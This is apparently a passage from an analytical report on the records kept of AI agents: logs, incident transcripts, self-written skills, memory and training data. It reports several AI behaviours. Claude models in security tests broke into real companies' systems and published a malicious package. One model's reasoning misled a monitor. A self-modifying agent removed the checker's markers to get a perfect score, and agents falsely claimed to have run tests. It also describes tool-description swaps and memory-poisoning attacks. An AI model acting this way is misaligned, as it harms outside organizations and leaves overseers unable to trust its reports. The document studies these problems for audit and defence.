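Codex's logs contained no skill events, but they did contain the path of the skill file, and Codex returned the right answer in all 42 runs, so it had clearly done the work. An auditor therefore couldn't conclude from the missing events that Codex didn't use skills. Qoder's logs, by contrast, showed apparent failures in every run, including clean ones, and pointed to the right step in only 6 of the 24 failures. Gao ran each combination once, and the results describe particular versions of the logs and of Gao's software for reading them, so they don't rank the agents.

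A language model given the raw logs reported a failure in all 18 clean runs across the three agents. When Gao first sorted the events into the stages of a skill's use and marked how each event was known, the same model reported no failures.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from security tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of 141,006 runs had found three incidents. In each, the prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and Claude broke into the systems of a real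 organization while looking for a fictional one.

The earliest of these dated from April, so the transcripts had been available for about three months. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular, the company that built the test environment, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

The review had also missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search because there was so much to read and it wanted to disclose quickly, but the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, an evaluation organization that has agreed to investigate the incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that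 this test was also Irregular's.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those of sub-agents, training environments and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding them again is some evidence that the method works, but four incidents are a small test, and Anthropic already knew about them when it set up the search. The first pass could have missed a run that reached the internet without leaving an address or similar sign in its transcript, and the search could not find runs that nobody recorded.

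The transcripts gave the order of Claude's actions in great detail. Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30 of 1,881. Between actions 60 and 69 it decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and it succeeded around action 1,400. Events on other companies' machines are less certain, because a transcript contains only what those machines sent back. Anthropic has since corrected two such details. PyPI removed the package in under an hour, not about 90 minutes, and an internal research model got into one neighbouring system, not several.

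In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation, which was based only on what Claude had written in its reasoning. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real only three times.

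Anthropic also edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from stored points. In restarts from just before it committed to the upload, stronger signs of a real target made the model acknowledge that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of restarts, the same as before. That makes it hard to believe that the attack was a sincere mistake, although Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. An outsider with only the transcript could not have run these experiments, which also require access to the model.

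A record needs to include the model's reasoning and also let a reader leave it out, because the reasoning can mislead a monitor or help it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, which kept asserting that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the case of the internal research model, the monitor caught the behavior only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. It flagged nothing when it had only the tool calls and results.

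Anthropic could read all the records, and Irregular conducted its own investigation. The public got one lightly redacted transcript, from the Mythos 5 run. In July, Anthropic said it couldn't release the others for now because it had to protect the organizations Claude had attacked.

All this assumes that the transcripts are genuine. METR investigated the OpenAI case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

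### When the log is gone

Agents' output often outlives the logs, and once someone pastes it into a report or a ticket, the information about which agent wrote what is lost. Nian and colleagues describe a method, implicit execution tracing, that hides this information in the text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes. An auditor with the register of keys moves a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for the points where the best match changes.

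In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, but not who had communicated with whom. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the share assigned correctly fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while other methods reached at most 4.2%.

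The method scored far higher than its rivals, but the result is still poor. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the score is simply the share of correct picks, the method did about as well as guessing. The rivals scored so far below chance, however, that the measure may be stricter than that share.

Even at its best, the method has narrow uses. The agents' owners have to install it before the text is written, so it can't help with old output. It identifies the author of a passage, so it might tell the security firm's client which of several agents wrote a paragraph of the final report. But it can't show whether that agent ever ran the flaw search, because the wording of a report can't prove that a tool call happened.

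### Recorders, replays and reruns

A run recorder saves a run's history as it happens, so that nobody has to reassemble it later. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that captures messages as they leave and enter the agent's software. It therefore records what the agent sent to the model and the tools, which may differ from what the harness logged. It saves these records in a folder of ordinary files, called a run capsule. Because it captures only messages entering and leaving the agent's software, it can't record what happens inside the model provider or the public database.

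By default, when the recorder has an error, NovaFabric logs it and lets the agent continue, perhaps leaving a gap in the capsule. Most engineers would want this, since a broken recorder shouldn't stop a working product, but a regulator might prefer the agent to stop.

In a mocked replay, one of several ways to replay a capsule, the agent's code runs again, but NovaFabric supplies the recorded answers in place of the live model and tools. If the code departs from the recording, the replay ends with an error. The security firm could use this to replay the June run without touching the client's machine. Seyedkazemi Ardebili presents no new measurements, and the published evaluation of NovaFabric was done before it could replay recorded tool results, so it is unclear how well that feature works in practice.

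Running the agent again from the start is, in his words, "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Zhou measured how much the answers vary by sending 100 prompts ten times each to nine models, with the setting for randomness at zero. The comparison counts the positions at which two answers *O* and *O′* have the same character, and divides by the length of the longer answer:

$$\text{CharMatch}(O,O') = \frac{|\{i : O_i = O'_i\}|}{\max(|O|,|O'|)}$$

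When reruns of the same model were compared using CharMatch, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, GPT-4.1 scored 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. CharMatch heavily penalizes small differences, because one extra letter near the beginning shifts everything after it. The average similarity of reruns was 0.538 by CharMatch and 0.839 on a measure that compares vocabulary. These scores are for single answers, but an agent takes hundreds of steps, and a small early difference can lead it to call another tool, get another result and reach a very different outcome. The outside services will also have changed by the time of the rerun.

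A replay of a stored run shows only what the model did that time, so estimating how often it would do the same requires rerunning the model. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model recognized that it had broken into a real company and stopped. A replay would show it stopping every time. When Anthropic restarted the live model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. The transcript was accurate, but anyone who relied on it to predict the model's behaviour would have been far too optimistic.

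### From a history of use to a history of ability

Saved records of old runs can help show when an agent gained an ability. Until August 2026, the earliest known case of Claude breaking into a real system during these tests was from April, but the overlooked transcripts included one from January. The security firm could search its own runs for the first time its agent read one customer's order from another customer's account. The agent may have gained the ability before that date, because it may have gone months without a job that called for it, or used it in a run that nobody kept.

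Agents and developers also use past runs to make later changes. The agent wrote version 3 of its web-shop skill during a job, and the transcript of that job is the best evidence of what it had seen when it decided that one account was too few. During training, developers score a model's runs and use the scores to adjust its weights, so the training transcripts in Anthropic's search are also part of the history of how Claude was made. If a firm deletes its transcripts after a month but keeps the skills its agents wrote from them, it will soon be using skills whose origin it can't look up.

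## Skills, tool definitions and memories that are rewritten in use

An agent that writes its own skills can gain an ability during an ordinary job, without a new model or a new release. Its notes to itself can change how it handles the next job, and so can the descriptions of its tools, which other companies may edit. The model acts on all of this text, yet most of it is stored in files with no record of who changed them or why.

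### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

In the common format, a skill's SKILL.md file opens with a short header containing the skill's name and a one-line description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. Its folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million published skills, including some duplicates, in spring 2026 for *SkillsBench*, which tests whether skills help agents. An earlier count in January had found 37,000. Of the 767,430 skills they could download, 60% were a single file, and the median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long.

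At first the harness puts only the skills' names and descriptions into the model's input. If a description seems to fit the task, the model asks for the whole file, then opens the skill's other files as the instructions call for them. This saves space, but it means the model chooses a skill by its description, which can stay the same while the rest of the skill changes. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when Claude opens Anthropic's skill for PDF files, the log of the run shows that it read the instructions but not whether it followed them.

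### From a run to a retired file

Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, reviewed 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, on skill libraries that change over time. Li found that many libraries are still written once, rarely versioned, and only weakly connected to the runs that would show whether a skill still works. The table compares what a record should contain at each stage of a skill's life with what a plain folder of skill files contains.

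| Stage | What the record should contain | What a plain folder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from runs | which runs, how they ended, who judged them | nothing |
| Proposed skill | the text, its author, the reason for it | the text |
| Check | the tests, the number of attempts, all results | nothing |
| Admission | who approved which exact version, and for what use | perhaps the date of the file |
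| Retrieval | every run that loaded the skill, and in which version | nothing, though the harness may log it |
| Revision | old and new text, and the runs behind the change | the newest text, unless the owner uses version control |
| Retirement | the date, the reason and the retired text | nothing, once someone deletes the folder |

An agent can report success on a job it failed. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service that their company runs. It stores an agent's claim of success separately from any verification of it, and a tool or outside system must register before it can verify a result. The service also counts a failure and its successful retry as one piece of evidence, so that repeated attempts at one job don't look like experience of several jobs.

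Admission also has a security purpose. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major agent marketplace and used them to steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

Ding and colleagues found that most skill libraries do not re-test a stored skill before an agent uses it. Libraries also have little basis for deciding when to retire a skill. According to *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), current libraries cannot establish what one skill contributes or whether a newer model still needs it.

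### An approval that no longer fits

The security firm's skill for testing web shops, from the earlier example, might have the following history. Its name, "order-access check", and its description, "Test whether one customer can read another's orders", never change.

| Version | Date | What the agent does | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 April | logs in with the client's test account, tries the order numbers next to its own, stops when one opens | an engineer reads and approves it |
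| 2 | 7 May | the same, in a browser where the shop needs one | none |
| 3 | 19 May | creates two accounts and tries to open one's order from the other | none |
| 4 | 24 June | where sign-up is closed, searches the shop's files for working logins | none |
| 5 | 8 July | downloads every order that opens, to count how many are exposed | none |

Each change solves a problem the agent had just run into, and none looks outrageous compared with the previous version. But the engineer approved a test that stops at the first order it can open, and by July the agent is using other people's passwords and copying customer records. If the firm's register identifies approved skills only by name, it still lists this one as approved.

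Real libraries drift in similar ways. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a rule for reading numbers off scanned documents that a model kept editing as new cases arrived. The rule first required the agent to keep units, as in "10 mg", then to drop units already stated in the question, and it later changed again for currency. In a spreadsheet library that the model edited without seeing earlier edits or the runs behind them, the skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, with repairs that referred to particular cells in particular spreadsheets. The edit histories made it possible to work out how this had happened. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that once a model had stored an incorrect skill, later tasks often inherited the mistake, though Claude Opus 4.6 did improve its library by revising it.

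An approval can become outdated even if nobody edits the skill, because the services and software packages it relies on change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that extracts a skill's assumptions about its surroundings and tests whether they still hold. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, and with the best model it caught 76% of known breakages. An approval record therefore needs to identify the skill's exact text, including its scripts, and the versions of whatever the skill depends on.

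### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Another company may change a tool's definition. The definition of the firm's flaw-search tool, for example, comes from the data company's server. Suppose the firm approved the description "Search published flaws by product and version". A month later the server sends a longer description, which adds that results are better if the query includes the shop's configuration file. The model treats this as an instruction and starts sending the file, including the passwords in it. Nobody at the firm has edited anything, and the tool still has the same name.

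The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack of this kind in April 2025. Its server first offered a harmless tool that returned random facts. After the user approved it, the server replaced the tool's description with one that made the agent leak the user's WhatsApp messages through a different, trusted tool.

A harness can guard against this by storing a hash of each definition when someone approves it, and asking for approval again if the server sends a definition that doesn't match. The firm should also keep the full text, since a hash can show that a definition changed but not how. Neither would reveal a change in what the server does if the description stayed the same, for example if the data company began selling the queries it received.

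### Memories that the agent edits

Memory files are harder to control, because editing them is part of the agent's job. Take the firm's note that a client's machine drops idle connections. During one job the connection drops, the agent asks permission to reconnect, and an engineer replies that it needn't ask again today. The agent adds this to the note. Weeks later, while tidying its memory, it shortens the note to "no need to ask permission on this client's machine", which makes a one-day permission permanent. If the agent overwrote the old note, nobody can recover what the engineer agreed to.

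Outsiders can exploit the same habit. Chalef and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA, in which someone without access to an agent's memory uses ordinary queries to get the agent to write harmful entries there itself. Each entry therefore needs a record of the run in which the agent wrote it, the source of the information (a user, a tool result, a web page), and the text it replaced. Without the source, a reader of the file cannot tell whether a sentence is an instruction from the firm or text from a stranger's web page.

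Memory is also hard to separate from skills. Xia and colleagues count a standing instruction file as a skill, even if the harness loads it in every run. A note like the one above changes what the agent does, but a firm that governs only the folder labelled "skills" will miss it.

### Do skills help, and does it matter who writes them?

Jiang and colleagues' figures, a gain of 16.2 points from curated skills and a loss of 1.3 from self-written ones, came from an early version of SkillsBench. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same gain from SkillsBench but gives 0.0 for skills written by models. That zero is doubtful, and SkillsBench now has newer results.

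In the June 2026 version, Li and colleagues gave 87 tasks to 18 combinations of model and harness, three times with skills and three times without. Human-curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points, although results were worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. The skills had an average quality score of 10.1 out of 12, against 6.2 for published skills in general, so a typical user should expect a smaller gain.

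Model-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points on the three combinations that the researchers tested. However, the model had to write each skill before attempting the task, under instructions not to solve it, so the test covers advice written in advance and not lessons from experience.

An audit of selected runs found that the content of the skills was only part of the problem. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. An unread skill shouldn't make an agent worse, so some of the loss remains unexplained. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up its attempt writing skills before it produced an answer. The audit's clearest example of a bad skill is doubtful. The skill told the agent to treat a 3D scan's coordinates as millimetres, and the test marked the answer wrong, but ten days later the maintainers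 changed the test to accept millimetres as well.

SkillsBench also changes while keeping the same name. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of the current 87 tasks appear in an 86-task version that an earlier study used, and that some of the shared tasks now have different instructions, skills or environments. A SkillsBench score without a version number is therefore hard to interpret.

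#### Learning from experience

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests the case that SkillsBench left out, in which a model writes skills after doing the work. Its 180 tasks cover six environments, such as debugging code, processing data and scheduling, each with five families of six related tasks. The agent does three tasks in each family and gets feedback, and a separate model call may then write or revise a skill. The researchers then freeze the skill library and give the agent the three harder tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a larger request, another includes a tempting shortcut, and the last requires several skills together.

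In one control, the agent had no skills or memory. In the other, it could read condensed records of its earlier runs, which had not been turned into skills. The table gives the average change in success rate on the harder tasks, relative to the first control, across ten models in three harnesses. The figure for run records is the average success rate with them, 37.6%, minus the first control's average, 34.7%.

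| What the agent had | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Records of its earlier runs | +2.9 |
| Human-curated skill, revised after every attempt | +0.8 |
| Self-written skill, revised after every attempt | +0.4 |
| Human-curated skill, revised only after failures | −0.7 |
| Human-curated skill, never revised | −2.4 |
| Skill written before any attempt | −2.6 |
| Self-written skill, revised only after failures | −2.6 |

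Each model faced 90 harder tasks, so one task is worth 1.1 points and the small gains amount to less than one task per model. The loss for skills revised only after failures is more convincing, since eight of the ten models got worse. The human-curated skills were deliberately incomplete, to leave the agents something to learn, so their poor results don't contradict SkillsBench. Run records did better than any kind of skill. Lei and colleagues think that when models condense a run into a skill, they drop details that later turn out to matter. This gives a firm a practical reason to keep records of its old runs, whether or not an auditor wants them.

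Testing skills only on the tasks they were written from can lead to approving skills that make an agent worse at new tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its original tasks with skills it had written itself, it succeeded on 48.9% of them, up from 38.9% without skills. On harder new tasks, its success rate fell from 37.8% without the skills to 32.2% with them.

#### The ablations in *Library Drift*

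Zhang and colleagues got far better results from self-written skills. They took 100 programming problems that Claude Opus 4.7 did not reliably solve, used 60 to develop skills, and tested on the other 40. Over 100 rounds, the model wrote skills from groups of similar failures, and a separate step chose one skill, or none, for each problem. The library held at most 50 active skills. Success on the test problems rose from 25.8% at the start to an average of 58.4% in the last ten rounds. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers changed one at a time and ran each version three times. The gain here is the average success rate in the last ten rounds minus that in the first ten.

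| Version | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Full system | +32.8 |
| Skills written but never shown to the model | +0.2 |
| Closest match always used, with no chance to decline it | +7.7 |
| No style guide for writing skills | +18.7 |
| Skills retired after less evidence and under a stricter rule | −1.9 |
| Limit raised from 50 to 100 skills | +31.7 |
| Either of two duplicate filters removed | +37.4, +36.3 |
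| Style guide rewritten every ten rounds | +37.2 |

The style guide and the chance to decline a skill clearly helped, but the duplicate filters did not. Retiring skills too quickly removed nearly all the benefit, because it left only two active skills in the library. The researchers call this actively harmful, but they base that on a drop smaller than one problem in 40.

The paper's main warning is that libraries get worse if they grow without limit, and none of these experiments tests it. No version removed the limit or switched retirement off, and doubling the limit made little difference on average, though results varied more between runs. The retirement rule has a flaw as well. It gives each skill *s* the score

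$$\hat{c}(s) = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}}$$

and retires the skill if the score is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. That is the same as a success rate of 45% or less. The formula never subtracts what the model would have achieved without the skill, so a skill that raised success on very hard problems from 25% to 40% would score −0.20 and be lost. An entry of "retired for poor performance" needs the comparison beside it.

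Later work supports the idea that self-written skills can help. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the same paper, reports a gain of 22 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, though that figure compares the start with the best of 20 rounds. Chalef and colleagues had a strong model solve tasks and turned its verified runs into skills. Three weaker models then did the same tasks with these skills, and their pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly on tasks the strong model had solved. These benchmarks didn't test whether the skills help with new tasks. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which has no results yet, would compare hand-picked skills with whatever an agent finds in an installed library, with and without memory from earlier work.

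A skill's usefulness depends not only on whether a person or a model wrote it, but also on whether the model has tried the task, what feedback it got, how the harness chooses skills, and how closely the next job resembles the last. A record that lists only "model" as a skill's author omits these other factors.

### How products keep history

Chalef and colleagues note that the standard format defines how to package and load a skill, but not how to learn, verify, version or govern one. Claude Code and Codex can both load the same skill folder, but the only record of how it has changed is whatever its owner has chosen to keep.

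Xia and colleagues reviewed 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers, and mapped eight of the systems in detail. The eight mostly had working ways to supply and choose skills and to control what the skills could do. The researchers rated 15 functions as partial or not established, and 14 of these were in evidence and feedback, the part that connects runs to later revisions. Developers have put much less work into recording how skills perform and change than into delivering them.

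Some of the details bear directly on approvals:

- **Claude Code.** A skill's header can list commands for the harness to approve in advance. In one documented example, a skill for saving code gets three Git commands approved for a single turn, while its instructions can stay in the model's input for longer. A record needs both durations. It also needs every edit to the header, because a change there can widen what the agent may do without asking.
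- **Copilot CLI.** GitHub's agent also documents advance approval of the tools that a skill lists, so the same applies.
- **Codex.** In Gao's tests, its logs contained no skill events at all, so an auditor would struggle to match a run with the version of the skill it used.
- **OpenClaw.** Li describes SkillClaw, a research system that revises shared skills using the sessions of many users of this personal agent. One person's agent may therefore load instructions that changed because of a stranger's session, and the record of why is in somebody else's conversation.
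- **Hermes Agent.** Xia and colleagues turned their requirements into checks and applied them to Hermes and to another system, Deep Agents. Between them, the checks exposed a way to use the command shell to get round rules on file access, and a mismatch between a previewed change and the change that the system applied. The second fault is a nasty one for records, because a reviewer could approve one text while another went into service.

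Zep's service and Ratchet keep much more. In Zep, each version of a skill is immutable, and a reviewer can see which events support each cited field. Restoring an old version creates a new one, so the faulty version stays in the history. The agent gets a copy without the citations. Before admitting a candidate skill, the service relies on scans, checks of the evidence and, if the customer wants one, a human reviewer, but it doesn't run the skill. These checks establish where an instruction came from, but are weaker evidence that it will work.

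Ratchet measures results and logs every attempt. It never deletes a skill, so a retired skill keeps its evidence and can be used again. If performance stays well below its best for five consecutive rounds, the system restores the library from the best round and archives the failed state. That archive could be as useful as the current library to a firm trying to learn what its agent could do in May.

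### Agents that rewrite their own code

The most complete histories come from research systems in which an agent edits its own program. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. A model analyses tasks that the parent failed and suggests an improvement. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes its child. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20%, without any change to the underlying model's weights.

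Anyone with access to the archive can trace the best agent's ancestry back to the original, reading each edit and the score recorded with it. The archive also keeps weaker agents, including dead ends and some mediocre agents that had good descendants. A company that saved only its successful releases would have no record of these.

The tree was useful when something went wrong. Some agents claimed to have run tests that they hadn't, so the researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect them. The score alone would have looked like a success, but the archived code contained the edit.

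The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), a successor, chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform, so it can't run without its family tree. *Hyperagents* (2026), another successor, lets the system edit both the agents and the procedure that proposes improvements, so a complete record has to include changes to both.

A commercial agent would be harder to document this way. These experiments create versions one at a time on a known set of tasks, and the researchers kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's model fixed, so they did not have to record model changes in its tree. The security firm's agent changes during paid work, on systems it may never encounter again, and its model provider can replace the weights in the same month.

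### Forbidding changes during a session

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes that the harness verify each skill when a session starts and then freeze it until the session ends, so that agents cannot change their skills while working. If an agent tries to edit a loaded skill, a person decides whether to allow it, and the harness records the decision with hashes of the text before and after. An approved edit becomes a new skill, which must pass verification before the next session. Metere's company, Enclawed, has its own open-source software with a similar design.

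Each skill has one of four levels: unverified, declared (a trusted signer has examined it), tested, or formally proved. For an unverified skill, the harness asks a person before every irreversible action, such as sending an email. A declared skill can take the irreversible actions listed in its manifest without asking each time. A signature alone isn't enough for this, because it shows who endorsed a skill but not what the skill does. The levels are also meant to reduce the number of actions people have to approve, because Metere argues that people who have to approve everything will soon click "yes" without reading.

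The levels would mean very little if an agent could load a tested skill and rewrite it a minute later. The freeze prevents this, so an auditor who knows which version was in use at the start of a session also knows which was in use at the end.

The main objection to the rule is that it limits agents' ability to adapt, which is the reason people let them write skills. If an agent discovers that a service has changed and a step no longer works, the faulty skill stays loaded until someone restarts the session. This hardly matters for a twenty-minute job, but it could be a serious handicap for an agent that runs for weeks, and the operator would be tempted to restart it constantly or drop the rule.

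SkillEvolBench offers some support for frequent changes. Self-written skills did 3.0 points better when the model revised them after every attempt than when it revised them only after failures. But every version of the experiment froze the skill library before the harder tasks, and the model made all its revisions between tasks. Metere's rule would allow those revisions if each task were its own session, so the benchmark can't show how much an agent loses when it has to wait for the end of a session.

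The amount of testing that verification requires may be a bigger problem. By the statistical bound that Zhang and colleagues use, 100 trials are enough to be 99.9% confident that a measured success rate is within about 20 points of the true one. With 20 trials, the margin is 44 points. A firm can settle for less confidence, but an agent that revises ten skills a week would still need hundreds of test runs a week, and many jobs have no realistic test environment. Firms would therefore probably verify new versions by having another model read them, which takes little effort but proves much less.

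The rule also has to cover more than skill files, because an agent that can't edit its web-shop skill can write the same new steps into its memory and follow them from there. Freezing memory too would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't even note that a connection had dropped.

Xia and colleagues distinguish a repair within one run from a lasting change to the skill, which suggests a compromise. The agent could work around a broken step in the current job, log the workaround, and save its proposed revision for review. In the web-shop example, the agent could still have suggested version 4 after finding the sign-up page closed on 24 June, but an engineer would have read the line about searching the client's files for working logins before the next job began.

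## How training forms abilities and habits, and what its records can show

Training changes a model's weights, whereas editing a prompt, a skill or a memory does not. Training happens in the developer's data centres, may last for months, and produces a file of billions of numbers with no record of when, why or by whom they were set. To learn how a model acquired an ability or an odd habit, an investigator needs the records the developer saved during training, and most developers publish very little of them.

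### What each stage leaves behind

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published unusually full records of its Olmo models, so they are a convenient guide to the stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained a model with 32 billion weights, also called parameters.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learned to predict the next token in 5.5 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web and scientific papers. This stage gives a model most of its general knowledge. Midtraining continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve maths, code and question answering. The team ran this stage twice in parallel and merged the resulting models. A further stage trained the model to handle long documents.

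The result was a base model, which can continue a text but isn't yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turned it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

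| Stage | Training material | What the developer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | trillions of tokens of existing text | documents and their order, code, settings, checkpoints |
| Midtraining | a smaller, selected set of text | the same, plus trial mixtures and the choice of runs to merge |
| Supervised fine-tuning | requests with example answers | the examples, and who or what wrote them |
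| Preference tuning | pairs of better and worse answers | the pairs, and how someone ranked them |
| Reinforcement learning | answers that the model writes during training | prompts, sampled answers, every reward score, the scoring code |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and anyone who has it can test the model as it was at that point. The institute's first model, described in *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints, saved at intervals of 1,000 steps, and with tools to look up which data was used at each step. If an ability appears between two checkpoints, a researcher can read the training text used between them, although that may be billions of tokens.

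Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to reconstruct afterwards. In the other stages, the training text exists before training starts, but here the model produces it during training, and anything the developer doesn't save is lost. Some developers save a great deal. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that included saved training transcripts.

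### Where the goblins came from

The fullest public account of someone tracing a trait through such records is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which is about ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

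With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI investigated again. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", added a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

The prompt explained some of this, since a model told to be playful will use odd metaphors. But the habit had also been growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow the personality prompts. Its staff used Codex to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that contained neither, which kept questions about fantasy novels from distorting the result.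 The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

The goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI measured how the rate at which the model mentioned the creatures changed during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the rewarded setting to the others.

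Reusing model outputs probably spread the habit further. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on answers that contain the habit learns it as a normal way to write, then produces more such answers. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The wider investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

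OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting, so OpenAI added a line to Codex's standing instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the line, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

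| Question | Record that OpenAI used | Could an outsider have done this? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the word more common? | word counts in ChatGPT traffic before and after a launch | roughly, with a private collection of chats |
| Where does it occur? | traffic divided by personality | no |
| What encouraged it? | sampled answers and reward scores from reinforcement learning | no |
| Did it spread to other settings? | rates of mention during training, with and without the prompt | no |
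| Did it reach later models? | fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 | no |

A patient outsider could have asked ChatGPT the same questions under each personality and found that Nerdy was the worst. That would have been a fair substitute for the second step, but the other three steps depended on training records, for which there was no substitute. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that outsiders did notice the instruction in Codex soon after GPT-5.5 came out. The instruction showed that OpenAI had a goblin problem but contained no hint of the reward that had caused it.

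The investigation is persuasive, though it leaves some gaps. OpenAI does not say how much higher the reward scored answers that mentioned creatures, or report training a model without that reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt is consistent with the habit spreading, but also with some other part of training favouring creatures under every prompt. Finding goblins in the fine-tuning data does not show how much of the habit came from that data.

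The company held all the records and had measured the habit in November, but it still had not found the cause when it began training another model with the same fault.

### Why an ability is harder to trace

An investigator can't search for a word to trace the ability to find a way into another customer's orders, as OpenAI could with "goblin". They would have to test successive checkpoints for it, with enough attempts at each to distinguish a real change from luck. Saved outputs help only if some training task happened to call for the ability.

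Comparing reward scores would also be much less useful. The Nerdy reward stood out because it favoured something unrelated to its purpose. When a reward for finishing programming tasks works as intended, it will favour every ability that helps to finish them, including some that would also help an attacker.

An ability also tends to have several sources. The security firm's agent probably learned how web shops identify their customers from pretraining, how to use the browser from fine-tuning on tool calls, and how to persist over hundreds of steps from reinforcement learning. If all three are necessary, the ability can't be credited to any one of them. Having several sources also makes an ability difficult to remove. OpenAI could filter goblins out of its training data with almost no harm to the model, but a developer who filtered out everything about web programming would ruin a coding model.

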